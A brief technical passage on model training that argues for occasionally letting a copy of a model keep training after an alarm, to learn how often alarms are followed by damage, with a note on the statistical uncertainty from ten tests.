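A developer who turns back at every alarm never finds out which ones were false. In some runs, it is worth letting a copy of the model continue at the original learning rate to see whether damage follows and after how many steps. Even if damage follows in all of the first ten tests, the true share of alarms followed by damage could still be as low as 74%.
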